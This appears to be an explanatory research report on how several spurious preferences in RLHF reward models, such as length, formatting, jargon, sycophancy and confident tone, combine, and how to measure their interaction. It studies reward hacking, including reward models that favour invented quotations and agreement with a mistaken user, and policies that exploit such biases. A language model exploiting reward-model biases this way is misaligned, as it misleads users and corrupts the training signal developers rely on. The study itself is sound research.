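# How multiple spurious preferences interact in learned reward models

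## What is a spurious preference, and what would it mean for two to interact?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer written by a language model. Developers train it on comparisons in which people or other AI systems choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then use the score in place of human judgement to train a language model further through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick one answer out of many.

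A spurious preference, or bias, is a reward model's tendency to score an answer higher for a feature that does not make it better. Reward models tend to learn such biases along with real quality. The best-known is a preference for length, and others favor formatting, flattery or a confident tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier work documented these biases in isolation. But one reward model can have several, and one answer can be long, bulleted and flattering. Do the effects then add up, or do they interfere with each other? If a developer removes one bias, what happens to the rest? These questions are hard to state properly without knowing where the score comes from and what developers do with it.

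### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one unit gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

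*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to older models of human choice. Suppose a judge perceives each answer's reward plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is exactly the logistic formula. A unit of reward therefore has meaning only relative to the noise in the judges' choices.

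Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer reads the language model's final internal state and outputs one number, the score r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the training loss for a single comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two units, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

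A preference label records which answer won but not why. A reward model can therefore lower its training loss by using any feature that differs fairly consistently between winning and losing answers. Accuracy is one such feature, and word count is another if the winners tend to be longer.

The comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined. Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This ambiguity is harmless, but ambiguity about the features is more troublesome. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable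 from one that matters. If every longer answer in the data was also more complete, fitting can't reveal whether the judges cared about length or completeness.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. The language model itself doesn't change. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

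Reinforcement learning does change the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this drifts into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy. (KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) Lambert describes it as the control that most RLHF implementations use as of 2026. The policy maximises

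average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β).

So a one-unit lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The size of the lead matters, not just which answer is ahead. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, and Lamparth and colleagues conclude that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

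Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the closed form around and solve it for the reward:

r(answer) = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, using the same loss as before. The policy has an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of its new and old probabilities. A bias in the comparisons can also end up in this implicit reward, and there is no separate reward model to inspect.

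### One pair of answers

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and states that scientists have recently shown that trees release a special "autumn hormone", which does not exist. The other correctly explains in two plain sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

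The gap is 0.0156, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 0.504 probability that the wrong answer is preferred. Best-of-n selection would still choose the wrong answer every time these two were the candidates. Under reinforcement learning, the gap would multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by 1.02 at β = 1 and by about 2.2 at β = 0.02.

We can't tell from this pair why the wrong answer scored higher. It is longer, bolder, more excited and more assertive than the right one, and any of these features, or some mixture, could have made up for the false claim. Researchers give the usual candidates slightly different names. The table shows what each would look like if added to the short, correct answer about leaves.

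| Feature | What the reward model favours | Added to the answer about leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words, with no more information | The point about chlorophyll again, in three further sentences |
| Structure and formatting | Lists, headings, bold text | The same two sentences as bullets, with "chlorophyll" in bold |
| Jargon | Technical terms that the question does not call for | "Foliar senescence entails chlorophyll catabolism" |
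| Flattery and agreement (sycophancy) | Praise for the user, or assent to the user's view | "What a perceptive question!" |
| Confident tone | Assertion without hedges | "Scientists have proved beyond doubt that..." |
| Vagueness | Broad claims in place of specific ones | "Many natural processes combine to create the colours" |

Five of the six rows follow the definitions of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The sixth, confident tone, appears as "assertiveness" in a more recent list, which *BiasReducer* (2026) takes from a benchmark of judging biases. That list also includes length, authority, beauty, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The two lists differ slightly on what counts as a fault, since concreteness is a superficial feature on the newer list and vagueness, roughly its opposite, is a bias on the older one. Presumably both can be right, because a precise-looking number may be padding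 in one answer and essential to another.

### Spurious or partly informative?

The same difficulty is clearer with length. A longer answer about leaves might repeat itself, or it might explain why some trees turn red and others yellow, which a curious reader would want to know. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because longer answers tend to be more comprehensive in the training data, and the reward model learns to favor length, which is easier to learn than comprehensiveness.

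A feature like this is partly informative because it only sometimes accompanies real quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the exploitation of surface features in terms of traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. That description fits "What a perceptive question!" well, but it fits only some of the words that make a response longer.

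Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features, the expected true quality of an answer does not depend on it. If the quality does depend on it, they call the feature structurally relevant. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the audit distribution, the set of answers used to test the reward model. Length could be spurious on a set of one-fact questions and relevant on a set of requests for tutorials. The definition also classifies each feature as a whole, so length will usually count as relevant even though much of its influence on the score may be undeserved. The definition cannot separate the useful words from the padding, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would require causal assumptions that preference data alone does not support.

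So a good reward model shouldn't have to ignore length altogether. Bharadwaj and colleagues set a more sensible target. They measure how often a reward model and people each favour the version of an answer with more of some feature, and an ideal model would match the human rate. On this view, a reward model has a spurious preference for length to the extent that it rewards length beyond what it is worth. A length penalty can therefore overcorrect. If it removed all influence of length, it would also remove the credit for explaining the red leaves.

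### The interaction term

Take the correct answer about leaves in four versions: plain, padded to twice its length, set partly in bold, and both padded and bold. Score all four with the same reward model. The interaction between length and bold text is

I = r(both) − r(length only) − r(bold only) + r(neither).

Suppose the plain version scores 0 and each feature alone raises the score to 1. If the version with both scores 2, then I = 0 and the effects are additive. If it scores 1.3, then I = −0.7 and the features compete: the joint effect falls short of the sum. This could happen if the reward model had learned something like "this answer looks as if it took effort", for which either cue is nearly enough. If the version with both scores 2.6, then I = +0.6 and the features compound, as they might if bold text only counted once there was enough text to organise. (The labels assume that the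 model favours each feature on its own. If one of them lowers the score, I is still well defined but "competing" is no longer a good word for a negative value.)

Equivalently, the formula is the difference between what bold text adds to the long answer and what it adds to the short one.

The four signs in the interaction term I sum to zero, which cancels the harmless ambiguity in the reward, a constant that depends only on the prompt. For the same reason, one can compute I for a DPO-trained policy from the log-ratios of the four versions. Doubling every reward doubles I without changing its sign, so it makes sense to report an interaction as a share of the single effects rather than as a bare number.

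Rankings, however, are usually not enough to determine the sign of I. Replacing the additive scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 with their exponentials gives 1, 2.7, 2.7 and 7.4, which keeps the order the same but changes I from zero to about +3. The order determines the sign only in extreme cases, such as when bold text raises the score of the short answer but lowers that of the long one.

All four versions are necessary. Most tests of bias use a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer meant to differ in only one feature. A pair for length and another for bold text give three of the four scores, but not r(both). *BiAxisBias* (2026), which studies bias in language models rather than reward models, states that its main design changes one factor at a time and so does not identify interactions. A separate analysis in the paper uses a full grid of 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 conditions.

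Some tests have the opposite gap. For one of its benchmarks, *BiasReducer* collects real pairs of answers where one is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. This is a reasonable way to find cases where style and preference conflict. But a reward model that fails on such a pair could be following the length, the formatting or the combination, and the result doesn't show which.

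The full grid can't always be filled either. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks, whose number cannot exceed the length of the answer. A very short answer cannot contain twenty of them, so one corner of the grid is empty. Length also limits the number of bullet points and headings, but it mostly doesn't limit flattery or confidence, since a short answer can be as flattering as a long one.

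Averaging I can also hide interactions, because I is defined for a particular answer to a particular prompt. In a reward model, length and bold text could compound on tutorial requests and compete on factual questions, leaving an average interaction close to zero.

### Reward units and win rates

A win rate, the share of comparisons that the version with the feature wins, is a poor scale for measuring interactions. Researchers often report bias as a win rate because win rates are easy to read and to compare with human choices.

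Suppose two features each add exactly one unit of reward and don't interact. A plain answer beats another plain answer with probability 0.50. Adding one feature raises this probability to 0.73, and adding both raises it to 0.88. The first feature appears to contribute 23 percentage points and the second only 15. Applying the interaction formula to the probabilities gives 0.88 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.50 = −0.08, which wrongly suggests that the features compete. The result is negative only because the logistic curve flattens as it nears 1.

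The error can also go the other way. If the same versions face a stronger rival that scores two units above the plain answer, the plain answer wins with probability 0.12, one feature raises this to 0.27, and both raise it to 0.50. The first feature adds 15 percentage points and the second adds 23, so the biases appear to compound, even though the reward model is still additive and only the rival has changed.

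In the first comparison, the two effects would look additive in win rate only if the version with both features won with probability 0.96. That requires a lead of 3.23 units, whereas additivity in reward predicts 2, so a considerable compounding effect in reward would look like no interaction. If each feature were worth two units, additive win rates would require a probability of 1.26, which is impossible. Strong biases will therefore nearly always seem to compete when measured by win rate against the plain answer.

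The measure used by Bharadwaj and colleagues counts wins without probabilities, which discards even more information. A pair counts as one win whether the margin is 0.0156 or 5. This is enough to compare the model's choices with human ones, as the measure is meant to do, but it shows little about how two effects combine. In this report, "additive", "competing" and "compounding" refer to reward unless another scale is specified.

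### Data, score and policy

So far "interaction" has meant a property of the scoring function. People also use the word, or similar words, for correlations in the training data and for changes in what a policy writes after optimisation. Evidence about one of these three things does not establish another without further argument.

Two features are correlated in the data if they tend to occur together, which can be checked by counting them in the preferred and rejected answers. Long answers, for example, tend to contain lists because there is more to organise. Correlation makes it harder for training to attribute a preference to the right feature, but it does not imply a non-zero I. A reward model can give one unit of reward for length and one for bold text, strictly additively, even if nearly every long answer in its training data contained bold text. Conversely, two features that rarely occurred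 together in the data can have a large joint effect, because the model has to extrapolate when it scores an answer with both.

In the scoring function, the interaction is the value of I, which is found by scoring the four versions. When I is not zero, the measured size of one bias depends on how often the other feature appears in the answers being tested. In the competing case, where I = −0.7, length is worth 1 unit in a plain answer and 0.3 in a bold one. On a test set where a fifth of the answers have bold text, independently of their length, the average effect of length is 0.86. On the output of a policy that uses bold text nine times in ten, it is 0.37. The length bias seems to have shrunk by more than half, though the reward model has not changed. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that their own measure of reliance, a set of regression coefficients, depends on the chosen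 features and the set of answers as well as on the reward model.

Two features interact in the policy when optimising for one changes how much the policy uses the other. One can measure this by comparing the average amount of each feature in the answers before and after training, or before and after a change to the reward. The effect can appear even when the features do not interact in the score. Suppose the starting policy writes 40% of its answers both long and bold, 40% neither, 10% only long and 10% only bold. The reward model adds one unit for length and nothing for bold text, so it has no bias towards bold text and no interaction. With β = 1, the closed form gives a policy whose answers are long 73% of the time, up from 50%. Bold text also rises, from 50% to 64%, only because it tended to occur with length in the starting policy. Had the starting policy used the two features independently,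 bold text would have stayed at 50%. This kind of coupling helps make bias substitution possible, in which removing one bias changes how much the policy uses another spurious feature without improving true quality.

Conversely, an interaction in the score may not change behaviour. The four versions scored 0, 1, 1 and 1.3 under the competing reward model, and 0, 1, 1 and 2.6 under the compounding one. The order is the same, so best-of-n selection from the same candidates, with ties broken in the same way, would return the same answers under both. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 would produce different results. Relative to the starting policy, it would multiply the odds of the long, bold version against the merely long one by 1.35 under the competing model and by nearly 5 under the compounding one.

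## Which biases does one reward model hold at the same time?

A typical reward model has most of the biases that researchers have looked for. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases about length, expressions of uncertainty, agreement with the user, the position of an answer in a list, and the writing style of particular language models. All five models had all five biases, but the sizes vary a lot, and even the direction of the length bias differs between models.

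### Counterfactual pairs and human judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the features length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in four reward models. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and produced a counterfactual pair of answers to each question. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers generated the sycophancy questions themselves because each had to contain an opinion to agree with. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

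To make a pair, the language model GPT-4o first wrote an ordinary answer. It rewrote the answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The reward models scored the two rewrites, not the original. Rewriting has side effects, such as smoother phrasing, which should roughly cancel if both versions have them.

Two numbers summarise the choices:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher reward

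miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of three human judges choose differently

Matching the human skew is not enough on its own. A reward model can do so exactly and still be miscalibrated, if it favours the long version as often as people do but on the wrong questions. The table gives averages over the four reward models. (The bound for length follows from the overall mean of 39.4%.)

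| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Below people | About 50% | 40.6% |

By this test, structure is barely a spurious preference. It has by far the largest skew, but its miscalibration is the smallest because people also liked the structured versions.

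Jargon is the opposite case. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, which is a bias relative to people, who chose it only 20.9% of the time. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on 48.5% of the pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They disagreed on more than 50%. The models' choices on these pairs therefore didn't track human choices at all, and can't be described as human judgment plus a small bonus for jargon.

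The people whose judgments serve as the human reference agreed more about some features than others. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous decision as 1 and a two-to-one decision as two thirds. The score is 71.9% for length, which means about one in six majority decisions was unanimous, and 85.7% for vagueness, which means a little over half were. Some of the miscalibration on length may therefore come from questions on which people have no settled preference.

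The pairs also differ in more than the feature they are labelled with. In the paper's example for length, the short answer is a single line about the benefits of exercise. The long one adds a recommended daily duration and a mention of cortisol, so it contains more information and jargon as well as more words. In the example for vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of points with headings. The same reward models scored the more structured version higher nine times in ten, so part of the skew towards vagueness could be a preference for structure. Adding up the five biases would therefore risk counting some of them twice.

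### Questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues used questions that have a right answer, so they did not need human judges. To test for length bias, they had each reward model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. The correct solution averaged 171 words in its concise version and 477 in its verbose version, while the incorrect solution averaged 184. A model without a length bias would choose the correct solution equally often whether it was concise or verbose.

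The other tests change something else:

- For uncertainty, the answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
- For sycophancy, the user's message suggests an answer, and the researchers record how often the reward model favours agreeing with it. They count only questions that the reward model gets right when the user suggests nothing.
- For position, the correct option moves between places A to D in a multiple-choice question.
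- For style, the researchers check whether the reward goes up or down when an answer is more typical of one language model than of nine others.

| Reward model | Correct answer made verbose | Correct answer hedged | Agrees with a wrong user | Spread across positions | Link with model style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63% | 27.7 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43% | 17.2 | 0.12 |
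| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24% | 7.8 | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58% | 10.8 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 31% | 7.6 | 0.11 |

The columns for verbose and hedged answers give the change in accuracy in percentage points. The spread across positions is the standard deviation of accuracy on mathematics questions, also in percentage points. The link with style is an average absolute correlation.

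A reward model can have a small bias of one kind and a large bias of another. Skywork-Llama-8B has the smallest length effect but the second-largest penalty for hedging, while the least sycophantic model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, is in the middle on length. Five models are too few to tell whether some biases tend to occur together, especially as three of them share a training pipeline.

### Which way the length bias points

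The older DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise, which is about chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. It was mostly choosing the longer text. The four newer models were between 7.5 and 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to eliminate the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect, so that a model scores a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

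The sign of the correlation between reward and length also depends on which answers are tested. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a broad mix of tasks, reward rises with length in all five models, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, and some of the longer answers may be better. Lamparth and colleagues used a stricter measure, comparing 64 sampled answers to the same prompt. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the average correlation was 0.134 on general requests and 0.022 on mathematics problems. For the AllenAI model, it was negative on general requests (−0.061) and positive on mathematics problems (0.030).

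This makes it hard to say why the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to favour longer answers, while most of those in the table above tend to favour shorter ones. Two differences probably matter: the newer models had different training data, and one set of tests used ordinary chat questions while the other used mathematics.

### Confidence and agreement

The penalty for hedging is more uniform. An ideal reward model would prefer a direct answer when the answer is right and a hedged one when it is wrong. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 100.0% of the mathematics questions, both those it ranked correctly and those it ranked wrongly. The AllenAI model did better on one dataset of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers. There it preferred the direct version in 84.6% of cases when its ranking was right and 23.5% when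 it was wrong.

The two studies of sycophancy test for different behaviours, so their seemingly conflicting results are compatible. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for a validating tone and found that reward models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Fein and colleagues tested for assent to a false claim and found that every reward model agreed with a mistaken user at least 24% of the time, on questions it could otherwise get right. A reward model could give no extra reward for "What a perceptive question!" and still reward an answer for repeating the user's mistake.

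Agreement is also only partly a fault. When the user suggested the correct answer, the AllenAI model favoured agreeing 99.6% of the time, compared with 58% when the suggestion was wrong. Agreeing is right in one case and wrong in the other, and the feature is the same. (Language models that act directly as judges, without a separate score, are a different matter: Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three of them chose the validating version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.)

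### Position and writing style

Unlike the other biases listed, position bias comes from the question, not the answer. The reward model scores the same correct answer differently depending on where it appeared among the options in the prompt. DeBERTa favoured the last position, while the four newer models favoured the first. The effect was strongest in mathematics and often small elsewhere. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B varied by less than a point.

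The evidence on model style is weaker because it is only correlational. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 existing answers without rewriting any. The average correlations were about 0.1, which explains roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks, although correlations with individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16%. Answers typical of one language model may also be better or longer than others, so their style may not be the reason for the reward.

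### Biases that nobody had listed

All of these tests begin with a list of suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let a language model draw up the list instead. They studied Skywork-Llama-8B, which at the time led the RewardBench 2 ranking, and counted a feature as a bias if adding it raised the average reward while a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. The search runs separately for each topic:

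1. Several language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks at the scores and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring answers.
2. A rewriting model produces versions of each answer with and without each feature, making as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge compare them.
3. The program keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, asks for variations on them, and goes back to step 2.
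4. The survivors face new prompts, three different rewriting models and a significance test corrected for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

This produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest bias is a preference for three spaces between words. The search found it almost by accident, on prompts that ask the assistant's opinion of political events or figures. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the first candidate was "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41 even though the judge almost never preferred them.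 Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.41 gives a 0.60 probability of winning. The same preference appeared in most conversational topics that called for plain text.

Invented content had a much larger effect. For prompts about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured answers with a made-up quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they tested answers with false but plausible details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, equivalent to a 0.93 probability of winning, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16% of pairs.

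That follow-up also shows how hard it is to count biases. The fabricated quotation and the false details may be two biases or one, and the search results can't settle which, because they describe the text rather than the causes of the score. If both descriptions reflect the same preference, an answer with both features might score only slightly higher than an answer with one.

The search can also miss biases. Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model to test whether the proposal step would detect them. It detected them most reliably when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share did not. If no sampled answer contains a feature, the search cannot propose it at the start and can find it only through later variations, as it found triple spaces. Wang and colleagues also point out that a policy may never learn to exploit some of these biases, because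 it would hardly ever write such text to begin with.

In their check on formatting, the reward model favoured only one of seven features, bold text, on a broad mixture of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An average over all prompts would not have shown the preference for lists, so every figure in this section may depend on the kinds of prompts used.

### What people chose in the training data

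A reward model could learn to favor structure and jargon from its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their four reward models. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon.

They then returned to the counterfactual pairs and correlated the presence of each feature with the choices of people and of a reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, but the change of sign seems more important than the ratio, because it means that people, on average, mildly disliked the features the model rewarded.

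The gap between the 65.5% preference for structure in the training data and the model's 89.5% preference in the pairs does not necessarily mean that training amplified the preference. Answers in the training data differ in many ways, including in accuracy, which would weaken any link between structure and winning. People, too, favoured structure more clearly in the pairs, where little else differed.

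By contrast, answers with jargon were slightly more likely to be chosen in the training data, yet people disliked jargon when it was nearly the only difference between two answers. One explanation from Bharadwaj and colleagues is that judges notice a feature more when it is isolated. Another is that jargon in real answers tends to accompany something people do want, such as detail or expertise, and answers with jargon are chosen partly for those qualities. If so, the reward model learned to prefer jargon even though the people who chose the answers did not.

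### How the features go together in answers

The second explanation depends on features occurring together, and there is some direct evidence that they do. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the posts they used, other Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. A language model labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. The endorsing answers were about twenty words shorter (124.5 characters, 95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0) after controls for the model and the prompt.

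This may be because telling people they behaved badly takes more explanation and tact than telling them they did nothing wrong. Lamparth and colleagues also obtained yes-or-no verdicts from the models, and these verdicts had no reliable link with length (15.0 characters shorter, with an interval that just includes zero). So the link seems to depend on how an answer treats the author, not just on which side it takes.

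Because of this link, a reward model that prefers short answers would favour the endorsing answers on this forum even if it had no preference for endorsement. A sycophancy test on these answers that ignored length would wrongly count that preference for short answers as sycophancy.

Other kinds of sycophancy should go with longer responses, because praise adds text, while assent can replace an argument. In the sycophancy example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, adding compliments turns a 9-word sentence about exercise into one of 24 words. So sycophancy can go with shorter responses on a forum about personal conflicts, where the sycophantic answer leaves out the criticism, and with longer ones when someone requests feedback on a poem, where it adds admiration.

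The mix of prompts can also reverse the sign. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models to prompts designed to invite sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without protective instructions, the average score was 3.27 when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities and 1.72 when they asked for help with unethical acts. Differences this large can mislead if answer length also differs between the categories.

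Suppose that answers to requests for praise average 500 characters when plain and 600 when flattering, and that 80% of them are flattering. Answers to technical questions average 1,500 characters when plain and 1,600 when flattering, and only 10% of them are flattering. Flattery adds 100 characters in both categories. But if the two categories are equally common and someone pools them, flattering answers average 711 characters and plain ones 1,318, so flattery appears to make answers much shorter. Lamparth and colleagues controlled for the prompt, which protects against this error.

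Features can also become more or less closely linked as language models change. In Keough's audit, more sycophantic answers tended to be less truthful, with a rank correlation of 0.30 for the oldest of three Gemini generations, 0.41 for the next and 0.50 for the newest. These figures are tentative because the same judge model gave both scores in one pass and 94% of the answers got the top score for truthfulness. The sycophancy scores are also uncertain. On 73 answers that people rated too, their correlation with the human ratings was only 0.23, and the five raters included the author and three family members. If the trend is real, a reward model tested on one generation's answers will have to score a different combination of features in the next.

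The evidence on how length and confidence interact is mostly an argument about how hedges work. A hedge makes an answer less confident and also longer; the one that Fein and colleagues used adds seven words to a very short answer. Lamparth and colleagues reason that pressure for shorter answers therefore discourages hedging, and that reward models already reward the resulting confidence as if it were quality. Other things being equal, this would make confident answers shorter. But other things often aren't equal. Further assertions also lengthen an answer, and they make it more confident, as in the long and very assertive answer about the "autumn hormone".

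### From a list to a joint effect

Skywork-Llama-8B has one of the fullest lists of documented biases of any reward model. It penalises verbose solutions in mathematics and hedged answers nearly everywhere, about three times in ten favours an answer that agrees with a mistaken user, and rewards bold text, invented details and triple spaces. Each test varied only one feature, so the results don't show whether an answer with several of the rewarded features would score very well.

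The entries don't share a scale or a set of prompts either. Verbosity lowers this model's accuracy by 7.5 points and hedging lowers it by 27.1, but the verbose answers were worked solutions and the hedged ones were single statements. Adding the two gives a predicted loss of 34.6 points for a verbose solution that opens with a hedge. The true loss could be smaller, since seven hesitant words may have little effect on the score of a 477-word solution, or larger, if the model penalizes a hesitant opening more in a long solution, as a sign of confusion.

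## When several favoured features appear in one answer, do their effects add?

Checking the predicted loss of 34.6 points would require a two-by-two design with four versions of each worked solution: concise and direct, concise and hedged, verbose and direct, and verbose and hedged. The four scores give the interaction term I for that problem. Averaging I over many problems shows whether the effects add overall, though the average can hide problems where they compete or compound.

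An interaction takes more data to measure than a single effect. Suppose the exact wording of each version adds a random error to its score, with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. The effect of one feature is a difference between two scores, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.71. The interaction I combines four scores, so its error has a standard deviation of 1.0. Measuring I as precisely as a single effect therefore takes about twice as many problems, such as 200 instead of 100. Scoring a few hundred extra answers takes little compute, but writing them is hard.

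### Why the four versions are hard to write

Few features of a text can be changed without changing others. Adding a list, for example, usually means adding an introductory line and makes the answer longer. Bold text is about the easiest feature to change alone, because removing the asterisks leaves every word in place. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) removed features such as bold text from existing answers that contained them.

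Even with bold text, researchers have to decide what counts as the same amount in a short answer and a long one. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 for each bold phrase and its score depends on nothing else. If each answer gets one bold phrase, bold text adds 0.1 to both scores and I = 0. If the long answer is ten times as long and gets ten bold phrases to keep the density the same, bold text adds 0.1 to the short answer's score and 1.0 to the long answer's, so I = 0.9. Neither choice is wrong, but a study that reports an interaction needs to state which one it used.

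### Rewriting an answer twice

Researchers often ask a language model to write the second version of a text, and language models also make corrections that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos in nearly every text it rewrote, whatever change it was asked to make. A researcher who compares the original with the rewrite then attributes the effect of those corrections to the requested change.

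Their remedy is the double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues later used for their counterfactual pairs. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, for example, the language model shortens it and then lengthens the short version, and the estimate is the difference in reward between these two rewrites. Typing errors have been corrected in both, so the correction does not affect the difference. Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by planting errors only in reviews that began with a vowel, a feature that should not affect the reward. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Using a single rewrite, an initial vowel would appear to lower the score by two units, but the double rewrite correctly shows no effect.

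The effects of unintended changes cancel only if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. That is plausible for typing errors but less so for lists. A language model may well add a list when asked to lengthen an answer and remove it when asked to shorten one, and the estimated effect of length would then include the effect of the list.

The method also assumes a kind of additivity. Reber and colleagues suppose that the reward splits into one part for the unintended changes and another for everything else, with no interaction between the two. Take the competing reward model from earlier, which scores the plain, long, bold, and long and bold versions at 0, 1, 1 and 1.3. If the rewriter always adds bold text, both rewrites are bold and length appears to be worth 0.3. If it always strips bold text, length appears to be worth 1. The estimate would depend on the habits of the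 rewriter, although the reward model is the same. (Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as enough to show that the method can work, not as a description of real reward models.)

Double rewriting measures the effects of single features. It doesn't test for interactions, but it can hint at one. Reber and colleagues distinguish between the average effect of removing a feature from answers that have it and the average effect of adding it to answers that lack it, and they note that the two can differ substantially. They would be equal in a fully additive reward model, so a gap means that the feature's value depends on something else in the answer or the prompt, but it doesn't show what that is.

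The method could also extend to a full two-by-two design. If the instructions specified both length and bold text, neither would change unintentionally, and additivity would have to hold only for whatever else the rewriter altered. The rewrites are fairly inexpensive, as Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Three styles out of four

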